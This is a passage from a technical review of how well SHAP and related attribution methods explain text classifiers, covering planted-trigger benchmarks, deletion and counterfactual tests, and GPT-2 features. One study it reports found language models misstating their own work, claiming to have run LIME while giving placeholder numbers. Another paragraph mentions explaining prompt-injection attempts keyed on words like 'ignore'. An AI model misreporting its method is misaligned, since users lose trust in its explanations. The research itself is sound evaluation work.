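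The suite has 86 cases, and each model answered two versions of every case, one with three options and one with yes or no. The 0.8-billion-parameter Tev1 followed only 33.7% of the rules. Clef-Flash-9B, Tev1-4B and Nimble-9B followed 88.4%, 91.3% and 94.2%. Delaunay explained the answers of these four models, and only where the model had followed the rule. (Clef-27B followed 96.5%, but isn't among the models explained.)

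For each answer, each method ranked the words of the note. Precision is the share of planted words among the top k, where k is the number of active triggers.

| Planted rule | Answers | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP, log-odds | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 22 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| One trigger, with a near miss in the note | 24 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
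| Either of two triggers | 28 | 0.714 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Any of three triggers | 28 | 0.643 | 0.571 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.405 |
| Both of two triggers | 26 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.231 |

A near miss is a decoy such as "velvety" beside the real trigger "velvet". All four methods also had perfect precision when the trigger appeared with unusual capitalization.

The results match the derivations. With two redundant triggers, both versions of KernelSHAP ranked the two triggers at the top in all 28 answers. Removing one trigger left the probability between 0.97 and 0.999, so the leave-one-out effects were tiny, and that method's top two words included only 1.4 triggers on average. With three redundant triggers, the top three words included an average of 1.9 triggers under leave-one-out and 1.7 under LIME. When the rule required both triggers, removing either one meant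 the rule no longer applied, and leave-one-out ranked both at the top every time.

LIME probably does poorly with three triggers because it gives more weight to texts close to the original, which usually still contain another trigger when one is removed. KernelSHAP gives very short texts just as much weight as those close to the original, and in very short texts a single trigger often determines the classifier's answer.

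Delaunay points out that a single list of SHAP scores cannot show whether the rule was "or" or "and". To tell them apart, he calculated a Shapley interaction score for each pair of leading words, which is negative when either word is enough and positive when both are required. The next table shows how often this method found the right words with the right sign. The last column uses a simpler calculation, which removes the words of a pair from the full text one at a time and then together.

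| Planted rule | Interaction in probability | Interaction in log-odds | Removals from the full text, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two triggers | 82.1% | 100% | 89.3% |
| Any of three triggers | 57.1% | 89.3% | 3.6% |
| Both of two triggers | 100% | 92.0% | 92.0% |

Using log-odds helped with redundant triggers, where the probability was close to its ceiling, but gave slightly worse results when both triggers were necessary. Removing only a few words from the full text reveals little, as the 3.6% figure shows, because if a text has three redundant triggers, removing any two still leaves one and the classifier's answer stays the same.

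### What the trigger test rewards

Precision measures whether a method finds every planted word, which favours methods that share credit. The test could instead have scored methods on finding a single deletion that changes the answer. With redundant triggers, no such deletion exists, so leave-one-out effects near 0 would be correct, and a user who deleted the word with the top SHAP score would see almost no change. Camburu and colleagues warned against this kind of comparison, which uses one type of correct explanation as the standard for methods that aim at another.

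Delaunay also removed the top-ranked words in growing batches, which doesn't require knowing the triggers. With two redundant triggers, the probability fell by 0.72 on average under either KernelSHAP ranking, 0.62 under LIME and 0.46 under leave-one-out. SHAP's advantage is therefore useful to someone who wants a list of words to remove together. But batch removal also favours methods that share credit between the triggers, because the probability hardly moves until both are gone.

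Leave-one-out did better in two of Delaunay's other tests. In made-up clinical notes, 55 to 56% of leave-one-out's top words fell in the sentences that justified the urgency level, compared with 48 to 49% for both versions of KernelSHAP. Delaunay suggests this is because most notes had only one or two such sentences. In attempts to override a language model's instructions on questions with listed options, leave-one-out had a precision of 0.328 for suspicious words such as "ignore", compared with 0.228 for log-odds KernelSHAP and 0.087 for ordinary KernelSHAP. These texts had no planted rule, so the target words are only a guess at what the models used. Even so, a benchmark with fewer redundant words could easily have put the methods in a different order.

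The sample is also smaller than the design implies. Sixteen cases with two redundant triggers, two questions each and four models would give 128 answers. Delaunay explains 28 and describes them as all the answers that followed the rule, but three of the models followed about nine rules in ten, so the explanations must cover only part of the suite. The random rankings found no triggers in cases with two redundant triggers but reached 0.405 in cases with three, where chance would give roughly 0.2. This suggests that many of the answers share the same notes or the same random orders. The main text and the appendix are also inconsistent about whether there were 18 or 16 near-miss cases.

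Even with these problems, perfect recovery in 56 answers is reasonable evidence that KernelSHAP can find redundant words in short texts when each word has a very large effect. The code words moved the probability from almost 0 to almost 1, which ordinary words rarely do. The test provides no evidence about backtracking, because it has no model of the writer and doesn't start from a changed label.

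### Edit frequencies compared with SHAP on tables of data

The closest measured comparison between SHAP and scores from a changed label is older and doesn't involve text. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on three tables about income and credit, then explained 200 predictions from each. They generated up to eight counterfactuals per prediction and scored each feature by the share of counterfactuals that changed it. This is the edit frequency from the previous section, applied to columns instead of words. The method assumes that any feature can change without affecting the others, so it is not backtracking.

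Two methods generated the counterfactuals. The first, which follows earlier work by Wachter and colleagues, searches for a nearby input with the new label and repeats the search from random starting points. The second, DiCE, searches for a set of counterfactuals that are close to the original input but different from one another.

| Data | Features | Agreement of counterfactual scores with LIME and SHAP |
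|---|---|---|
| LendingClub loans | 8 | High |
| Adult income | 8 | Falls as the number of counterfactuals grows |
| German credit | 20 | Correlation below 0.25 for DiCE, sometimes negative; moderate for Wachter's method |

Much of the agreement on LendingClub comes from one dominant feature, the lender's own loan grade, which ranked first in 98% of predictions under LIME and 73% under SHAP. On the German data, the two features that DiCE ranked highest in 98% of predictions ranked 13th and 18th under LIME. The two counterfactual methods, DiCE and Wachter's, agreed less with each other than Wachter's did with LIME and SHAP.

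Mothilal and colleagues then tested whether the leading features could change a prediction on their own. On the German data, changing only one of the top three features produced the other label less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time. Changing the features outside the top three succeeded almost every time. This comparison is uneven because only one feature could change in the first test, while 17 could change in the second. But holding one leading feature fixed and letting all the others change also produced the other label almost every time, as expected if the features are redundant.

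Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers set up the methods. DiCE is designed to spread its changes over different features, so it often changes features that matter little. Counting how often a feature changes also ignores the size of each change. In a small example by Mothilal and colleagues, a model returns 1 if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, and both inputs are 1.

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
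|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, median input as background | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| SHAP, training data as background | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| DiCE frequency | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| Wachter frequency | 1.0 | 0.975 |

Lowering x₁ by about 0.11 or x₂ by just over 0.5 is enough to change the output. Both counterfactual methods usually changed both features, so how often they changed each one doesn't show this difference. SHAP's score for x₂ depends on the background. With the median input as the background, where both features are 0.5, x₂ gets no credit, because moving it from 1 to 0.5 leaves the total exactly at the threshold. Many training inputs have a lower x₂, and with those as the background it gets 0.28.

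The main experiments used the median background because using the full training data took too long, and Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that this may have weakened SHAP. Some of the low agreement may therefore come from the choice of background rather than from a difference between attribution and counterfactuals.

Agreement was lower still on a model that predicts hospital admission from 222 features. LIME and SHAP scores were almost uncorrelated, as were DiCE and SHAP scores when DiCE generated six or eight counterfactuals. Text classifiers also have many features, so edit frequencies and SHAP scores may well disagree about words too, but no published study seems to have measured this.

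## Whether SHAP scores predict measured effects in trained models

Delaunay could check explanations against planted words, but in an ordinary trained classifier the correct explanation is unknown. Researchers instead change the text as the word scores suggest and measure the classifier's response. How well SHAP performs depends heavily on how they change the text.

### Measuring faithfulness by deletion

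Let x be the full text, R the words an explanation ranks highest, and f the score of the label that the classifier gave. Two common measures of faithfulness are:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because deleting the words it marks as important should lower the label's score. Its sufficiency value should be close to 0, because those words alone should give nearly the same score as the full text. The table gives both measures for the three-word review.

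| Words in R | Comprehensiveness, "or" rule | Sufficiency, "or" rule | Comprehensiveness, "and" rule | Sufficiency, "and" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "refund" | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| "dull" and "refund" | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "dull" and "boring" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Either measure can mislead when used alone. Under the "or" rule, "dull" and "refund" together have a perfect sufficiency of 0, although the classifier ignores "refund". Under the same rule, "dull" and "refund" have the same comprehensiveness, because "boring" keeps the score up when either word is removed. Only the pair "dull" and "boring" does well on both measures under both rules.

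A deletion curve extends comprehensiveness to several sizes of R. The researcher deletes the top 10% of words, then the top 20%, and so on, and plots the classifier's score or accuracy at each stage. A smaller area under the curve means the score or accuracy falls faster, so the ranking is better. Another measure is the rank correlation between the word scores and the leave-one-out effects.

All of these tests favour methods that delete words. Deletion-based SHAP averages differences in the value function v(S), and comprehensiveness and sufficiency are differences in the same function. Leave-one-out scores correlate perfectly with leave-one-out effects by definition, while SHAP scores lower because it shares credit among redundant words. A gradient method measures the effect of tiny changes to the numbers that represent each word, so it could describe the classifier's behaviour near the original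 text accurately and still do badly on a test that removes half the text.

A deletion test can also reproduce the error it is meant to detect. Camburu and colleagues call the high rank of "Tastes" in their example "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" an artefact of deletion, but comprehensiveness for a single word would confirm that rank.

### SHAP and gradient methods on BERT

SHAP does well on deletion tests. *FITCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) compares SHAP and LIME with plain gradients and integrated gradients as explanations of BERT classifiers for news topics (AG News) and film-review sentiment (SST-2). Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from an empty input to the actual one. The table shows one of the paper's three sets of results. "LOO" is the rank correlation with leave-one-out effects.

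| Measure | Gradient | Integrated gradients | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, news | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Comprehensiveness, reviews | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Sufficiency, news | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Sufficiency, reviews | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LOO, news | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| LOO, reviews | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

SHAP and LIME lead on every measure. This doesn't match the paper's conclusion, which names LIME and integrated gradients as the most faithful. LIME's small lead in the LOO rows is expected, since it emphasizes texts close to the original. The three sets of results correspond to three language models used elsewhere in the study, but they aren't three independent tests, because the word scores always explain BERT and two of the sets are almost identical.

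Wang and colleagues also tested whether more faithful scores lead to better counterfactuals. Their method, FitCF, shows a language model examples of successful rewrites, then gives it the words scored as most important to BERT's prediction and asks for a rewrite with a different label. They judged the rewrites by how often the label changed, how fluent they were and how close they stayed to the original. Rewrite quality correlated strongly with the faithfulness of the word scores. On news articles, for example, ranking the attribution methods by sufficiency gave the same order as ranking them by the quality of their rewrites.

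This link is weaker than it sounds. The comparison appears to cover only four methods, which can be ranked in just 24 ways. If the six comparisons (three measures on each of two datasets) were independent, the chance of at least one perfect match by luck would be more than one in five. The rate of changed labels also came from the language model that wrote the text, not from BERT, so the study connects words that influence one classifier's predictions with edits that change another classifier's label.

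Some of the detailed results show the opposite. With Qwen2.5-72B on news articles, plain gradients were the least faithful method, but rewrites based on them changed the label 77% of the time, compared with 39% for SHAP. Those rewrites also changed the text much more, with an edit distance of 0.99 of the text's length, compared with 0.34 for SHAP. When the researchers left out the important words while preparing the example rewrites, the rate of label changes fell by no more than 4.5 percentage points for SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients. The choice of words could therefore have had only a small effect on how often the label changed.

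### Replacing the important words

Deletion leaves a classifier with broken text, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, designed a test that avoids this. It uses a second language model, the editor, which they trained to fill gaps in a text so that the result fits a given label. The test then works as follows:

1. Rank the tokens of a text by their attribution scores.
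2. Mask the top 10% and have the editor fill the gaps to suit a different label.
3. Run the classifier on the new text.
4. If the label hasn't changed, mask another 10% and try again, stopping at 50%.

A better ranking should need less masking. The classifier was Gemma-2B, tested both after fine-tuning on each dataset and as a general instruction-following model. The table shows the average percentage of tokens masked for the fine-tuned version, with the range across three editors.

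| Method | SST-2 | IMDB reviews | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 32.2–34.8 | 29.1–32.4 | 42.9–45.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 33.4–36.6 | 32.7–34.4 | 42.0–43.0 |
| Gradient × input | 40.5–41.8 | 36.1–36.5 | 42.2–44.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.7–45.8 | 42.5–44.3 | 43.8–46.7 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1–45.9 | 43.3–44.2 | 44.0–46.5 |
| Random ranking | 44.3–46.0 | 42.7–43.8 | 44.0–46.0 |

KernelSHAP did no better than a random ranking. On the instruction-following model, it did slightly better than random for both sets of reviews, but the best methods needed less masking. This order of methods is almost the reverse of that in the FitCF study, where simple gradients came last.

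The fluent replacements don't explain this reversal. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that, for the fine-tuned model on SST-2, the attribution methods ranked much the same whether tokens were deleted, masked or replaced by an editor. The editors did make a difference for the instruction-following model. It assigned 20% to 81% of the SST-2 texts with deleted tokens a lower probability than almost any original sentence, compared with 1% to 11% of the edited texts. For this model, the rankings from the three editors agreed with one another, while those from deletion and masking did not.

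The way the researchers calculated the KernelSHAP scores is a more likely cause. To explain why the model preferred one label to another, they computed word scores for each label and subtracted one set from the other. Because Shapley values are additive, this subtraction gives the correct values for the difference between the two outputs. But for KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, they first rescaled each set of scores to the same vector length. Suppose one word adds 4 to the first label's output and 0.4 to the second's, while another word adds 1 and 0.1. The plain differences are 3.6 and 0.9. After rescaling, the two sets are identical, so both words get 0.

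The two methods that the researchers rescaled in this way performed about the same as random. The other methods used the plain difference and did better, at least on reviews. Sampling error may also have contributed, since Yang and colleagues found that KernelSHAP rankings from a few hundred coalitions barely agreed across seeds. The experiment is therefore good evidence about this version of KernelSHAP but weak evidence about exact Shapley values.

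The test also caps scores at 50%, the value it assigns to a text whose label never changes, so averages near 45% make it hard to tell a weak method from a useless one. The random ranking at least shows how well the editor does by filling unimportant gaps. Tan and colleagues' similar test lacked this baseline.

### Scores from queries and scores from the model's own account

Users can also ask a prompted language model which words mattered. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) compared such self-explanations with methods that query the model repeatedly. Entity resolution is a text classification task in which two records, such as two camera listings, are labelled a match if they describe the same thing and a non-match otherwise. They tested three models (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B) on ten datasets.

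SHAP was not among the methods tested. The closest was LEMON, which changes parts of the records, queries the model on each version and fits a linear formula, much as LIME does. CERTA takes a third record that the model labels differently, copies values from it into the original pair until the label changes, and repeats this with many other records. A field's score is the share of label changes in which CERTA had replaced that field's value.

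CERTA's score is therefore an edit frequency. Teofili and colleagues extended the score from whole fields to single words, so it is closer to a word-level edit frequency than Tan and colleagues' count of the words a model lists.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers removed between 10% and 90% of the features in order of their scores and plotted the labels' F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The area under the curve was below 0.1 for the query-based methods on nearly all datasets, and between 0.13 and 0.32 for self-explanations. Every difference between a self-explanation and a query-based method was statistically significant, and CERTA outperformed self-explanations by wider margins than LEMON did.

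LEMON has the usual advantage on a deletion test because it also masks features. CERTA copies in values from real records, so its success is harder to attribute to a similarity between the test and its own procedure. Another weakness of the measure is that it tracks accuracy, not the model's label. Removing words probably turns matches into non-matches more often than the reverse, so the curve may depend more on pairs that the model considered matches.

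The study also tested counterfactuals. When the models suggested changes to whole fields, the label changed 63% to 81% of the time, compared with 82% to 100% for the query-based methods. CERTA reached 100% throughout by design, because it keeps changing the record until the label changes.

A model's word scores also agreed poorly with its own counterfactuals. On average, no more than 5% of the words that a self-generated counterfactual changed were among those the model had scored highest. The query-based methods were more consistent, though less so for single words than for whole fields. This resembles what Mothilal and colleagues found on tabular data, where scores and edits also agreed less as the number of features grew.

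Teofili and colleagues then asked the models how they had calculated their scores. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and gave the formulas, but several of its answers called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb in which differences between the records counted against a match. Llama's accounts varied from one pair of records to the next. None of the models had run the calculation that LIME requires, which involves many separate queries.

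A self-explanation comes with the label in a single call, whereas query-based methods need a call for every altered record. The researchers' compromise, ELLMER, collects the features that appear most often in a model's answers to three different prompts, then has LEMON or CERTA search only among those. With CERTA, this changed the faithfulness measure by 0.01 on average, and the hybrid methods used between a tenth and a hundredth of the tokens. Self-explanations can therefore help narrow the search even when their scores are unreliable.

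This is indirect support for SHAP. KernelSHAP also queries the model and fits a linear formula, so it would probably beat self-explanations too, but nobody tested it here.

### Effects inside GPT-2

The most direct recent test of SHAP against interventions examines a model's internal features instead of words. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on sentences from SST-2.

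A layer of the model produces a long list of numbers at each token. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents this list using a few active features, out of 32,768 in this study, and then reconstructs the list from them. A feature often responds to a recognisable kind of text, such as complaints, and researchers usually label it by reading the passages that activate it most. This method shows what activates the feature, but not how the feature affects the model's output.

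Two interventions measure that effect. Ablation sets a feature to 0, and steering adds a chosen amount to it. The autoencoder then rebuilds the list of numbers with the changed feature, and GPT-2 completes its calculation. Xie and Al-Moubayed recorded how this changed the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful" as the next word. They compared each result with a run in which the autoencoder rebuilt the list from unchanged features, so that rebuilding errors would not count as effects.

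The researchers computed the SHAP scores on probes rather than on GPT-2 itself. These probes are small classifiers trained to predict a sentence's sentiment from the features at its last token. A linear probe was right 76.1% of the time and a small neural network 73.5%. A probe can rely on a feature that correlates with sentiment but has no influence on GPT-2's next word, just as "refund" correlates with bad opinions in the example. Even exact SHAP scores for the probe may then fail to predict the effect of steering.

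The next table shows the rank correlation between each method's scores and the measured effects of steering 116 features at the last token. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Without this correction, about one test in 20 would look significant by chance even if no correlation existed.

| Probe | Scores | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
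| Linear | SHAP | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Neural network | Probe weights | −0.011 | – |

SHAP and the two gradient methods give identical scores for a linear probe, so the table lists them once. Four of the 11 results survived. A further check used ten random selections of 20 features each. None of its 150 tests survived, but a test on only 20 features could easily miss a modest correlation.

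For the neural network, SHAP and the two gradient methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, far more closely than any of them did with the measured effects. Agreement among the three methods is therefore weak evidence that their rankings are right, because they use the same probe and baseline and can share any errors that come from either.

SHAP probably failed to predict the direction of effects because the researchers averaged each feature's signed SHAP value over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe, that average equals the feature's weight times the difference between its mean in those sentences and its mean in the 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same collection, so with enough data the difference would shrink to 0. Its sign depends mainly on which sentences were in the background. The sign of a probe weight doesn't depend on the sample, and probe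 weights did predict the direction of the effect. This result is evidence against averaging signed SHAP values over many texts, but it doesn't show how well SHAP works on a single text.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared scores and ablation effects within single sentences, which avoids the problem. Among the features active in a sentence, the average correlation between the scores and the size of the effect was 0.202 for the linear probe and 0.077 for the neural network. For the direction of the effect, it was 0.144 and 0.094. The scores for individual sentences predicted the effect of switching a feature off better than chance, but poorly.

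### Inserted and deleted sentiment

In another test, the researchers controlled the source of the change in sentiment by either deleting the only sentiment word in a sentence or adding a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral one. They then checked whether SHAP ranked the features whose activity had changed above randomly chosen ones. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a changed feature gets a higher SHAP score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance.

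| Edit | AUROC, SHAP for the sentence | AUROC, SHAP averaged over sentences | GPT-2's output moved the right way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment inserted | 0.792 | 0.792 | 70% |
| Sentiment deleted | 0.520 | 0.509 | 77% |

SHAP identified the features behind an insertion well above chance but not those behind a deletion, although deletions had a detectable effect on GPT-2's output slightly more often than insertions did. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, with each change too small to detect.

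The two edits also differ in position, since the inserted clause always comes at the end of the sentence, next to the token where the researchers read the features, while a deleted word can be anywhere. Adding a clause at the start of the sentence, or deleting only final words, would show how much of the gap is due to position. Features that drop to 0 after a deletion are also hard for SHAP to score, because the score can reflect only the difference between 0 and their average, which is usually low. Loncour and colleagues found a related difficulty with words when the evidence for a class was the absence of a name.

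The study covers one layer of one small, old model, and it tests internal features rather than words, so it can't show that SHAP scores for words predict effects equally poorly. But people who use SHAP scores for words often assume that a high score means a large effect, and that assumption failed here.

### Plausible explanations of random networks

A list of important words can look convincing even if the classifier has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which standard methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In one case, attribution maps for images still looked plausible after researchers randomised the model's weights. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which statistics uncorrected for multiple comparisons linked activity in a dead salmon to the emotions in photographs.

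In the paper's example, a BERT model with random weights processed 300 film-review sentences, and several patterns in its activations correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. A probe trained on those activations also predicted sentiment better than expected. The correlations result from running many tests, and a standard correction for this would remove them. The probe's success is harder to remove because even a random network passes on some information about which words a sentence contains.

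A similar mistake is easy to make with SHAP's word scores, although the example doesn't involve SHAP. Any classifier that responds to its input has a highest-scoring word. Even if a randomly initialised model's output moves only between 0.49 and 0.51, a plot that scales its colours to the largest value will show some words in a strong colour. If one of them is "boring", the plot seems to explain the sentiment. The Shapley values are correct, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from them that the model has learned to recognise sentiment.

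*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network and reporting a finding only if the trained network clearly does better. Researchers can randomise all the weights or only some layers, or use a partly trained version, depending on which alternative they want to rule out. The paper also recommends correcting for multiple tests and stating how uncertain each explanation is.

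To test SHAP scores on reviews, a researcher could count how many of the top five words appear in a list of sentiment terms, then repeat the count for 99 randomised classifiers. If no randomised classifier had a count as high as the trained one's, the probability of such a result by chance would be about 1 in 100. The 2021 study of retrained text classifiers used a similar control, comparing a trained model with one whose final section was untrained.

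We can't use a randomised network to decide which of several good explanations to prefer. The paper calls a result overdetermined when several causes are each enough to produce it, as "dull" and "boring" are under the "or" rule. It recommends more targeted interventions in such cases. For a text, this could mean deleting pairs of words.

### A SHAP plot read as a cause

Applied studies often infer causes from word scores without testing the inference. Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned three language models to detect phishing emails. Their best classifier, based on Gemma 2 9B and trained on three collections of emails, reached an F1 of 0.91. They then used SHAP to find out why it still made errors.

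One spam email that the model missed was a newsletter from SearchSecurity. "Security" and "Industry News" pushed the score towards "legitimate" and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR", which pushed it towards "spam". After inspecting SHAP plots by hand, Bobe and colleagues concluded that the model treats a formal, professional style as a sign of legitimacy, and called this rule "the direct cause of the model's primary failure mode".

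The plots support a narrower claim, that certain words raised the "legitimate" score across partial versions of certain emails. "Security" could have raised it because of its topic, because legitimate newsletters in the training data used the word, or because of the style the researchers had in mind. Style is a property of the whole email, and SHAP gave it no separate score. It also isn't clear that the model misclassified the newsletter. The researchers' own audit flagged 18% of the emails as possibly mislabelled, and a newsletter about computer security may well be legitimate.

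Replacing "Security" and "Industry News" with neutral wording and running the classifier again would test the claim about words. Testing the claim about style takes a rewrite. Someone could take known phishing emails and produce two versions of each, one in a professional style and one that changes just as much wording but keeps the original style. Both would keep the same request, link and sender. The effect of style is then

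average of [ f(professional version) − f(plain version) ]

where f is the probability of "spam". A large drop would support the diagnosis. If the two versions scored about the same, the cause would have to be something else that the newsletters share, such as their subject matter.

The result would also depend on what counts as style. Spelling mistakes and threats are themselves phishing cues, and a professional rewrite may correct the mistakes and soften the threats. Keeping both cues in the rewritten version isolates the effect of tone. A security team would probably prefer to let them change and measure the effect of the whole rewrite, because an attacker who polishes an email with a language model changes everything at once.

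Testing whether the model learned this rule from one narrow collection of corporate emails requires a different intervention. The researchers would have to retrain the classifier with equal numbers of formal emails under both labels and check whether the effect of style shrinks.

In another part of the study, Bobe and colleagues did make controlled edits to a legitimate email, adding a generic greeting, a suspicious link or urgent language. They observed that particular attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) responded to each cue, and they describe one of these patterns as a direct causal link between the component and the cue. The edits show that the cue affects the component. To find out whether the component affects the label, they would have to switch it off and check whether the label changes.
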